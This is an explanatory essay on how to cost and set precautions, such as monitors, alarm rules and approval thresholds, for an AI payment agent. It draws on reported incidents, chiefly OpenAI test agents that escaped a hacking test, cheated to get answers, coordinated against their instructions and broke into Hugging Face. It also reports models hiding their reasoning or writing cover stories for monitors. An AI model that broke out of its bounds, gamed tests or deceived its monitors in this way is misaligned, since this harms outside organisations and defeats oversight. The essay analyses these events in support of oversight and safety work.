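A more sensitive monitor catches more harm but raises more false alarms. In Anthropic's two-stage reviewer, a quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower check then clears most of those flags. On its own, the quick check stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check reduced the share of harmless actions stopped to 0.4% but increased the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

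Suppose the purchasing firm got the same rates on its 20,000 payments, two of them harmful. With the quick check alone, clerks would review about 1,700 false alarms a month, at a cost of $8,500, and catch 1.87 harmful payments on average. With both checks, they would review 80 false alarms for $400 and catch 1.66. Using the quick check alone thus costs about $8,100 more and catches 0.21 more harmful payments, or about $39,000 for each extra one. It is worth doing only for payments larger than that. These figures rely on error rates measured on a coding agent, but any firm can redo the calculation with its own rates.

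The person who sets the threshold should be responsible for both the losses and the staff time. Clerks who read the alarms will want fewer of them, while a security team blamed for a theft will want more. A vendor's default suits its average customer, who may not be sending money to strangers. In this firm the manager sets the threshold, and the agent's account must not be able to change it.

She should revisit the threshold when the evidence changes. The agencies recommend prioritizing cases in which a safeguard triggered or a person refused an action. A few refusals with the same cause are more useful for setting the threshold than a large number of approvals.

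### When nobody answers

Some requests will arrive when the clerk is ill, asleep or in a meeting. If silence counted as consent, a thief could get a request approved by waiting for a holiday, so the safe default is that the action does not happen. Anthropic has Claude Code follow this principle. After its reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person about each action, and it shuts down if it is running where there is nobody to ask. OpenAI's Codex stops its current work after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. It treats a review that times out differently from a refusal, because the lack of an answer is not evidence that an action is dangerous. The purchasing firm should also record timeouts separately from refusals, so that it does not mistake a staff shortage for a series of attacks.

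Alarms need a different default, because an agent that has set one off may still be working. In August 2026, after agents in its internal tests broke into another company's systems, OpenAI adopted a rule that its most severe alerts page researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) adds that the monitoring tools are meant to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the problem, so an hour could pass between detection and the pause.

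The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Without it, engineers who can't decide whether an alert is genuine tend to let an expensive training run continue while they investigate. OpenAI also clarified which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It aims to have severe alerts eventually shut down the activity automatically.

Rules for responding to alerts help only where monitors are running. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report for METR that an outside test found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as of July. OpenAI has since widened its coverage, as it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

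The purchasing firm could adopt the 30-minute rule with little disruption. A half-hour pause delays about 14 payments and an overnight pause delays about 330, but suppliers wouldn't notice most of these delays. Suppose an overnight pause costs $500 in late fees and extra work, and a severe alarm means that someone may be draining the account, up to the bank's cap of $3 million a day. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a one in 6,000 chance of being genuine.

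But the firm should reserve the rule for severe alarms. If each of the 1,000 monthly false alarms paused the agent for a separate half hour, it would be idle for 500 of the month's 720 hours, and someone would soon switch the monitor off. The firm might divide the work as follows.

| Event | Who responds | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Payment above $40,000 | A clerk releases the draft | It stays a draft, and the request goes to a deputy after four hours |
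| New bank details | A clerk phones the supplier | The old details stay on file, and payments to that supplier wait |
| Ordinary alarm about a payment | A clerk reviews it within one working day | The bank holds that payment and the agent carries on with others |
| Severe alarm, such as an attempt to use an account outside the agent's permissions | Whoever is on call, at any hour | The agent pauses after 30 minutes, and only the manager can restart it |

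Thirty minutes is short enough here because the bank holds each payment for a working day. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database in nine seconds. For actions that take effect at once and can't be undone, the firm has to require approval beforehand or remove the agent's access.

The last row of the table also requires someone to be on call. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company improved its alerting after the break-in, so that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A firm with a small accounts department may not want to pay for that. It can instead have the payment software stop the agent as soon as a severe alarm sounds outside office hours, and investigate in the morning.

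## Adding up what the precautions cost

As a precaution, clerks at the purchasing firm now phone suppliers and answer alarms. Payments also wait a day at the bank, a monitor uses computing time, and some invoices go back to people because the agent isn't allowed to handle them. The manager approved each precaution separately, but she also needs to know their total cost.

Precautions have five kinds of cost: staff time, computing, delay, work the agent isn't allowed to do, and evasion by people who find the precautions tiresome. The total should include only what the precautions add, because an agent needs some help even if nobody worries about harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people at OpenAI stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

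### A monthly bill for the purchasing firm

Suppose a clerk costs $40 an hour, so a three-minute check costs $2. Suppose also that handling an invoice entirely by hand costs $5 and that the vendor charges $5,000 a month for the agent. The firm's bill might then look like this.

| Head | What the firm pays for | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Releasing 40 large payments ($80), 20 calls about new bank details ($200), an hour each morning comparing pending payments with deliveries ($880), 80 payments that an automated reviewer stops ($400), a 5% random sample ($2,000) and 20 forged invoices to test the clerks ($100) | $3,660 |
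| Computing | A monitor that costs a fifth as much to run as the agent | $1,000 |
| Delay | Late fees on 100 urgent invoices ($1,500) and the inconvenience of the bank's daily cap ($80) | $1,580 |
| Work the agent may not do | 2,700 invoices that go back to clerks | $13,500 |
| Evasion | Nothing directly, but the firm gets less protection than it planned | Not in dollars |
| Total | | $19,740 |

Without the agent, the firm would spend $100,000 a month on clerks. The agent saves $95,000 of that, and the precautions use up about a fifth of the saving.

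The largest item is based on the 13.4-percentage-point drop in completed tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues found under a strict design. Routine invoices should be easier, so the firm's own drop could be much smaller. Each percentage point the firm recovers, perhaps by writing a rule for a common discount, saves $1,000 a month.

The total doesn't show which precautions are worth keeping, because they overlap. The cap costs about $80 a month and already limits the worst day's loss to $3 million. The strict design costs $162,000 a year and can reduce only the losses the cap still allows. Even if it prevented every $3 million day, it would be worth its cost only if such days would otherwise happen more than about once in 18 years, leaving smaller losses aside. The manager should start with the precautions that prevent the most loss per dollar, and stop when the next one would cost more than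 the additional losses it would prevent.

The figure for computing comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference computing (the computing used to run a model and get its outputs) that it covers. OpenAI limits this overhead by monitoring in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every fragment of text it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use much more computing. The percentage varies widely between workloads, and a firm that rents its model usually can't inspect the model's internal activity, so a quotation would be a better guide for it than the 20%.

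Conventional security has a similar expense. The NSA points out that a zero trust network may check access continuously rather than once, as older networks did, so the operator needs equipment to decide on many more requests, enforce those decisions and log them.

### Herley's calculation

Staff time is easy to underestimate because it seldom appears as a separate bill. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, worked out what it would cost if people followed the usual advice about phishing, in which criminals imitate a website to steal passwords. Experts told people to read web addresses carefully. About 180 million American adults were online, and Herley valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. If each of them spent a minute a day on the advice, the annual cost would be

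180,000,000 × 365 × $14.50/60 ≈ $15.9 billion

He put American losses to phishing at $60 million a year, so the advice would have cost about 265 times as much as it saved, even if it had stopped phishing completely. The losses came to 33 cents per user, so even with users' time valued at the minimum wage, advice that took more than 2.6 minutes a year to follow cost more than it could save.

The same reasoning works when the loss is time. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours recovering. That averages six minutes per user a year, so a precaution that takes everyone more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. Herley concluded that users were rational to ignore much of the advice, and that following some of it would do more harm than the attacks. He also knew of no evidence that a browser's warning about a faulty security certificate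 had ever saved a user from harm.

The purchasing firm could make this mistake after a scare. If it told all 500 office staff to spend a minute each working day looking for signs that someone had tampered with the agent's emails, the checks would cost about $73,000 a year. The clerk's morning comparison of payments and deliveries costs less than $11,000 and would probably catch more.

Herley's dollar figures are old, and his $60 million leaves out the time victims spent dealing with their banks. His argument also works best when individual losses are modest. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing in a year, so the harm to a victim was about 270 times the average harm per user. Herley thought users were right to care about the average. The firm can't rely on the average for its largest risks, since a single loss could ruin it, but it can for misfiled emails.

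### Precautions that people evade

Herley adopts from other security researchers the idea of a "compliance budget", the limited effort people have for following rules. Once they have used it up, they can follow a new rule only by dropping an old one. A user who stops reading web addresses has saved effort for something else, but the person who wrote the advice doesn't know which rule the user dropped.

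The NSA also warns that if administrators and defenders tire of denying access by default, the benefits of zero trust shrink or disappear. The benefits also won't appear if leaders won't pay for the programme or if users can get around its policies.

Many zero trust programmes remain partial. *Gartner Survey Reveals 63% of Organizations Worldwide Have Implemented a Zero-Trust Strategy* (Gartner, 2024), based on a survey of 303 security leaders, includes both full and partial implementations in that figure. It also reports that for most organisations the strategy covers half or less of their systems. Partial coverage can be sensible, since the NSA recommends introducing zero trust in stages. But an operator who budgeted for complete coverage and achieved half of it should not use the full benefit in the break-even formula.

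Some ways of evading a precaution do more harm than others. If a clerk skips a $10 phone call about new bank details, the firm loses the protection but saves the $10. If she releases a large payment without reading it, the supplier has still waited, and the manager wrongly believes someone checked. Some users of OpenAI's Codex switched off its limits to avoid approval requests, and so lost protection on every action, not only on the ones that annoyed them.

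The firm can easily measure some of this. If 20 suppliers' bank details changed last month and the phone records show 12 calls, eight changes went through unchecked. A reprimand might help, but the manager should first ask what else the clerks had to do at the time. If checking the random sample of 1,000 payments took up their time, halving the sample may protect the firm more than adding a rule about phone calls.

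### What OpenAI's pause cost

Precautions can be much more disruptive when they are added late. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company shut down a service it used for training, Help Net Security reports. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. Engineers had to decide case by case when research that ran code or used internet tools could restart. In mid-August, many workloads for Astra, a model then in development, were still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI moved its safety research into those environments first.

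OpenAI also redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller ones. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a figure.

*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai on OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models, gives some idea of what such a pause costs. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the three months to June, which implies expenses of about $1.5 billion a week. If the pause wasted 2% of two weeks' expenses, it cost nearly $60 million. The true share could be larger or smaller, partly because computers that stop training one model can often do other work. Some of the cost also comes later. Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release its next model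 soon, but that the pause would affect later releases.

A second halt followed in September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The KSL article does not mention the largest planned run, so it is unconfirmed whether that run has resumed.

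Outsiders can't check how much of the delay was due to safety. Liu relays suspicions that a company could use a safety pause as marketing or to explain away a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI had reasons to present the cost as large, since a costly pause looks responsible, but also as small, since its slow revenue growth had disappointed some investors. Its statements are fair evidence that the cost was substantial, but they can't be used to measure it.

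Earlier monitoring would probably have been cheaper. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the July evaluations, but the company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying this incident. Still, using a fifth more computing on those evaluations would surely have cost less than weeks of interrupted research. A two-week stop would cost the purchasing firm nearly $50,000 in extra clerical work, if it could find enough clerks at short notice.

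### Whether suspicion teaches models to misbehave

Some critics see another drawback in the way people write about AI. The text that language models learn from includes writing about AI. If much of that writing describes AI systems as likely traitors, a later model might learn that AIs behave this way and do the same.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents about whether Claude tends to cheat on tasks to earn a higher reward. The documents discussed cheating but did not demonstrate it, yet they could increase or decrease the models' cheating, depending on what they claimed about Claude. Further training of the kind vendors normally use removed the most severe forms, though subtler effects could remain.

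In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea from the start of training, on models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Extra documents about misbehaving AIs made the models noticeably more misaligned, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. The models were small by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest ones. Still, the result fits what Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs.

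So the worry is reasonable, but it applies much more to what vendors put in their training data than to what operators do. A vendor can leave out some of the writing about treacherous AIs or add a good deal about reliable ones, and neither step requires anyone to remove a payment limit. The purchasing firm's rules can affect a future model only if they become training data, and the firm can ask its vendor not to train on its records.

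Wording may still matter. The firm can write in the agent's instructions that a clerk releases payments above $40,000, without adding that the agent will probably steal. The instruction then describes an ordinary accounting procedure, and the control is just as strong. Researchers who study deliberate sabotage have less choice, since they have to describe it. They can mark their documents so that vendors can exclude them from training, but future models would then know less about safety research.

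### Whether limits could wrong the system

Strict limits might also wrong the AI systems themselves. The argument is that people owe some consideration to any system that has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Employers who watched a person constantly, deceived her in tests, altered her character and could end her existence at will would need a very strong justification. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, compare safety measures with such treatment and conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong.

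Nobody knows whether any current AI system has interests. But an operator who takes precautions because a model might be dangerous, without believing that it is, can't consistently dismiss its interests merely because they are unproven. He has to ask how likely the model is to have interests and how much a particular precaution would set them back.

For most of the purchasing firm's precautions, the second question is easier. Clerks have interests, but nobody thinks a bank wrongs them by requiring two signatures. A $3 million daily cap on payments does not obviously frustrate anything an agent could want, other than spending more. The comparison isn't perfect, because clerks agreed to the job, receive wages and can resign. But that objection is to putting the agent to work at all, and removing the cap would not address it.

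Other measures are harder to defend on these grounds. Staged dilemmas rely on deceiving the model, and retraining may change its goals. If a system did have interests, deception and retraining could matter much more than a missing permission. Operators can reduce the possible wrong by limiting access instead of using an intrusive measure when either would prevent the same harm. Developers can also make some decisions reversible. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so retiring a model need not destroy it.

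The argument therefore gives operators a reason to prefer some precautions to others and to keep the question open as evidence about AI systems improves, but little reason to let an agent send unlimited sums of money to strangers.

### Who pays and who gains

The person who orders a precaution often isn't the one who spends time or money on it. Herley compares people who write security advice to villagers who overgraze a common pasture, because the writers use up other people's time. He notes that American banks usually refunded stolen money, so customers who followed the advice were largely protecting the bank's money with their own effort. Security measures could also cost banks money. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers had needed help with a new password, at $10 each, the bank would have spent $48 million, nearly as much as the whole country lost to phishing.

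The manager at the purchasing firm gets the credit for preventing theft, while the clerks do the dull checking and the suppliers wait for their money. She will judge the cost of the checks more accurately if the clerks' hours come out of her budget and she asks suppliers what a day's delay costs them.

When an agent harms outsiders, the operator has the opposite incentive and may buy too little protection. Suppose the agent could leak a supplier's price list. The supplier would lose a $500,000 contract, while the firm would lose $20,000 in legal fees and goodwill. A precaution costs $3,000 a year and prevents 90% of such leaks. If the firm counts only its own loss, the precaution is worth buying only if leaks would otherwise happen more than once every six years. If it also counts the supplier's loss, the threshold falls to once every 156 years. At a likely rate of once every 50 years, a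 firm that counts only its own loss will refuse a precaution that saves the firm and the supplier together about three times its cost.

OpenAI's incidents also burdened outsiders. Its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even a harmless incident takes up someone's time. The US Department of Education had to check its website and databases after OpenAI's agents had been there, and it found no evidence of any impact.

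A company that pauses alone also risks losing business to rivals that don't. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown. Slowing down would be easier for either company if the other had to do the same. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there. Without a common rule, a developer's investors bear most of the cost of its pause, while much of the benefit goes to people who may never learn they were at risk.

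Suppliers can protect themselves with contracts that require the purchasing firm to pay for leaks, which would make the firm count their losses as its own. Strangers whose systems an agent breaks into have had no chance to negotiate such terms. Unless the law makes the agent's operator pay for their losses, they depend on the operator's willingness to spend money to protect them.

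## Keeping precautions in force and deciding when to relax them

People tend to become less willing to spend that money when nothing goes wrong. After a year without a bad payment, the purchasing firm's manager will see that the firm is spending nearly $20,000 a month on precautions and has seen no thefts. She may conclude, perhaps rightly, that it no longer needs some of them. But precautions can also lapse without anyone deciding to drop them, because staff skip one step, nothing happens, and they skip another.

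The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when people "become so much accustomed to a deviant behavior" that they no longer see it as deviant, even when they are far outside their own safety rules. Schneier (2016), who had earlier criticised worst-case thinking, quotes her account of this opposite failure. His example is a business jet that crashed on take-off in 2014 after its pilots had repeatedly ignored procedures, checklists and warning signs.

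Vaughan developed the idea while studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had known for years that the seals suffered damage in flight. Vaughan found that they repeatedly noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. In each review, they compared the latest damage with what they had accepted in the previous one. As a result, a standard that was conservative in 1977 had become very risky by 1986 without anyone choosing to move it that far.

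The purchasing firm could drift in the same way. Suppose it raises the $40,000 threshold for a clerk's approval by 25% after every three months without a loss. Each increase looks modest, but after two years the threshold is about $238,000, and the clerk no longer sees even the $200,000 payments. By then the firm has made 960 payments of that size. By the rule of three, it can conclude only that fewer than about one in 320 is harmful, but the check is worth its cost as long as at least one in 50,000 is.

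Those 960 payments also went well while a clerk was checking them. If she stopped three thefts, the firm's record of losses looks the same as if nobody had tried to steal. The manager should therefore count what each precaution caught as well as what got past it.

Herley worried about the opposite trend, in which the list of security measures can grow but never shrink. Both can happen in the same firm, since the rulebook may get longer while staff follow less of it. The essay *Normalization of deviance* gives the example of drivers who have to speed to keep up with traffic. Following a rule that everyone else ignores can be awkward or even dangerous, so a firm that no longer needs a precaution should abolish it openly instead of letting people ignore it.

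Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, drew attention to an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison had long worried that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until it caused a spectacular financial loss. An organisation that gets away with ignoring the danger comes to treat this as normal. With AI, a vendor may also replace the model during a run of good luck, a difficulty that Vaughan's engineers did not face to the same degree.

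### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They left one another messages in a shared internal service, although they were supposed to work alone, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 198. They then looked for the answers on the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They attacked another company without improving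 their scores. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it.

The models OpenAI's customers use come with standing instructions to stay within bounds, software that blocks dangerous hacking requests, and a second model that can review risky actions. The test had none of these. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning, covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not this test. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the company's procedures said staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests running at once.

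OpenAI had a good reason to remove the software that blocks hacking requests, because testers can't learn how well a model hacks if something stops it from trying. But that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, since a monitor can watch a test without helping or hindering the model.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team saw some of this, but its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
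| 27 June | Searched OpenAI's research network for openings during a hacking test | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of it and tightened access; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July; OpenAI, as a customer, asked the next day whether its own data were affected |
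| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled the passwords. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

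The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and some internal data. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for the company's own security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

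The decision of 27 June resembles one turn of Vaughan's cycle, since staff saw a sign of danger, investigated it and accepted it. An agent searching a network for openings may have looked like the hacking test working as intended. But part of the failure was simply that some of the people deciding what to do in July did not know what colleagues had seen in May, whereas Vaughan's engineers had the information about the seals and grew used to it. A fixed written standard helps against gradual acceptance of danger, but it can't help people who never hear about the warning, so there must also be a rule about who is told.

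### What OpenAI found afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the software and standing instructions that customers get, compared with the much lighter instructions OpenAI uses to test research models. If the same reduction had applied in July, about seven agents might have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. Seven might have been too few to pool so many discoveries, though one successful agent would have been enough for a break-in.

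The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI rechecked. The company's current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but someone would still have had to act on it. The test continued after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to prevent that kind of decision.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the findings, objects that OpenAI describes these measures as reducing misalignment when they only limit its symptoms. If a model refrains from breaking into other companies because of its instructions, it may break in wherever someone leaves those instructions out. Shortening the instructions could therefore be as large a change for the purchasing firm as switching to a new model.

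Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed similar break-ins by their own models in the following weeks. Anthropic's first announcement, on 30 July, covered the three security-test incidents described earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests but missed a set that it came across in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

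The January incident came from the same kind of faulty test set-up as the other three, and in all four Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, so anyone who judged Claude Opus 4.6 by its known record in the spring would have counted that failure as a success.

### Three grounds for relaxing a precaution

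Suppose the manager wants to stop paying $880 a month for the clerk to compare payments with deliveries each morning. She could argue that the agent can't cause the harm this check would catch, that other safeguards would stop that harm, or that the agent is well aligned and wouldn't try to cause it.

An argument from incapability might be that the agent could not forge delivery records well enough to hide a theft. This holds whatever the agent's aims are, but only until the firm gets a more capable agent, which may be soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of task that models complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On the paper's mostly software-related tasks, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year, and the best public models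 had reached 27 hours.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model can't do something. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR could not confidently measure its abilities. A test of one agent may also underestimate what many can do together. OpenAI's agents shared passwords and methods, so each could start where another had stopped.

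The second argument is that the remaining safeguards are enough. The manager might say that the payment software already rejects any invoice without a matching delivery, so the clerk's comparison adds little. On this argument, a firm can use a very capable agent without knowing its intentions. The argument no longer holds when someone changes the software, gives the agent a new tool, or stops maintaining the safeguard. It can also fail because of a weakness nobody knew about, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment the company had tested.

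Monitors that read a model's reasoning could also become unreliable if the model hides or misrepresents that reasoning. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading cover story for the people monitoring them. The bank's daily cap is more reliable because it works the same way whatever the agent writes.

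People can also use each of two safeguards to justify removing the other. The firm might drop the phone calls about new bank details because the morning comparison would reveal a theft, and a year later drop the comparison because everyone remembers the phone calls and assumes they still happen. To prevent this, the manager can record which precautions each relaxation relies on. Nobody may then remove those precautions without reconsidering the relaxation.

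Good alignment would be the best ground for relaxing precautions if a firm could establish it, because a well-aligned agent would behave properly even in situations nobody had foreseen. It is also the hardest ground to establish. The messages among OpenAI's agents show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on circumstances. One agent recognised that it should not harm real systems and paused, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents who read the message board refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

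Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the future of AI, told Nolan that the models had kept to the goal they were given but pursued it in an unexpected way. An agent can therefore do harm while pursuing its assigned task, so an argument that it is safe because it is aligned has to cover its methods as well as its goals. That argument no longer holds once the vendor retrains the model, and it weakens when the firm gives the agent longer tasks, a different kind of work or other agents to talk to.

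### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses all three grounds to argue that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It says that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from milder or occasional misalignment. Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if the models did have the severe kind, so the safeguards argument depends partly on the alignment argument.

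In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

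The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. That makes the criticism more credible, though it doesn't make up for what the reviewers could not inspect.

Agreement on these terms can quickly become outdated. If a model is rated low-risk mainly because its abilities are limited, a more capable model needs a new argument even if its training and safeguards are the same. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private information, reached a similar conclusion about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's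 early-warning threshold.

An assessment is more useful if it states which models it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its earlier assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to apply to future models within a specified scope. The purchasing firm can likewise record the model version, tasks and safeguards it assumes in each decision.

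The firm should not use Anthropic's rating as a reason to relax its own limits. The rating concerns catastrophes, and any model that can pay invoices can already do smaller harm, such as sending $200,000 to the wrong account.

### Whether to keep the strongest models inside the company

Some people at AI companies are considering never releasing their most capable models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some staff think the problem can be fixed. Others want the companies to stop training new models. A middle position is to reserve future frontier models for internal use, perhaps while still selling products built with them for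 business or science.

If a company keeps a model for internal use, criminals can't rent it, and the company can shut down every copy because it runs them all. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was already reserved for internal use. Such models work close to the company's own code and passwords, and they may run without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* rates catastrophic harm from misalignment as more likely in the company's own use of its models than in customers' use.

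An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Some employees still feared that executives would put profit first. Keeping models internal wouldn't remove that temptation, since a company can also profit from using them in its own research.

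Outsiders would also learn less about a model they could not use. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued after the break-in that people in the field need to see more of what happens inside AI companies before something goes wrong. Keeping a model internal therefore helps prevent misuse by outsiders but is no reason to relax precautions against the model itself. If anything, a company that keeps a model internal should apply the safeguards it uses for customers to its own use and add outside inspection.

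### A schedule for the purchasing agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to deploy agents in phases. An agent should start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and gain access and independence gradually. The operator should keep evaluating the agent to decide when to expand or reduce its role. The agent should not be able to move into riskier work by itself.

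The agencies don't say how much evidence each step needs, but the purchasing firm can work it out for ordinary errors. After n clean payments, a check is no longer worth its cost once the upper limit from the rule of three, 3/(dn), falls to the break-even probability, c/(eL). This happens when

n = 3eL/(cd)

If a check costs $2 (c) and catches half of bad payments (e), and staff notice half (d), then n is 1.5 × L, where L is the size of the payment in dollars. The firm therefore needs 15,000 clean payments before it stops checking payments of up to $10,000, and 60,000 before it stops checking payments of up to $40,000.

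| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Process last month's invoices with payments switched off | Staff can explain every difference from what the clerks paid |
| Drafts | Prepare all payments, each of which a clerk releases | One full month with at least 15,000 clean drafts |
| Small payments | Pay up to $10,000 by itself; a clerk releases the rest | 60,000 clean payments and drafts in total, after about two more months |
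| Routine payments | Pay up to $40,000 by itself; a clerk releases the rest | No further widening without a new assessment |

The agent could complete 15,000 drafts in just over three weeks, but checking for a full month also covers the month-end and nearly every supplier. Checking all 20,000 drafts costs $40,000. If 1,000 payments a month exceed $10,000, checking those payments for the next two months costs $2,000 a month. The slow start costs about $44,000 in total, less than half of what the agent saves in an ordinary month.

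A single harmful payment would raise the number of payments needed from 60,000 to about 95,000, or nearly five months' worth. The firm will be tempted to find a reason not to count it. Sometimes there will be a good one, but someone outside the purchasing team should have to agree before the payment is excluded.

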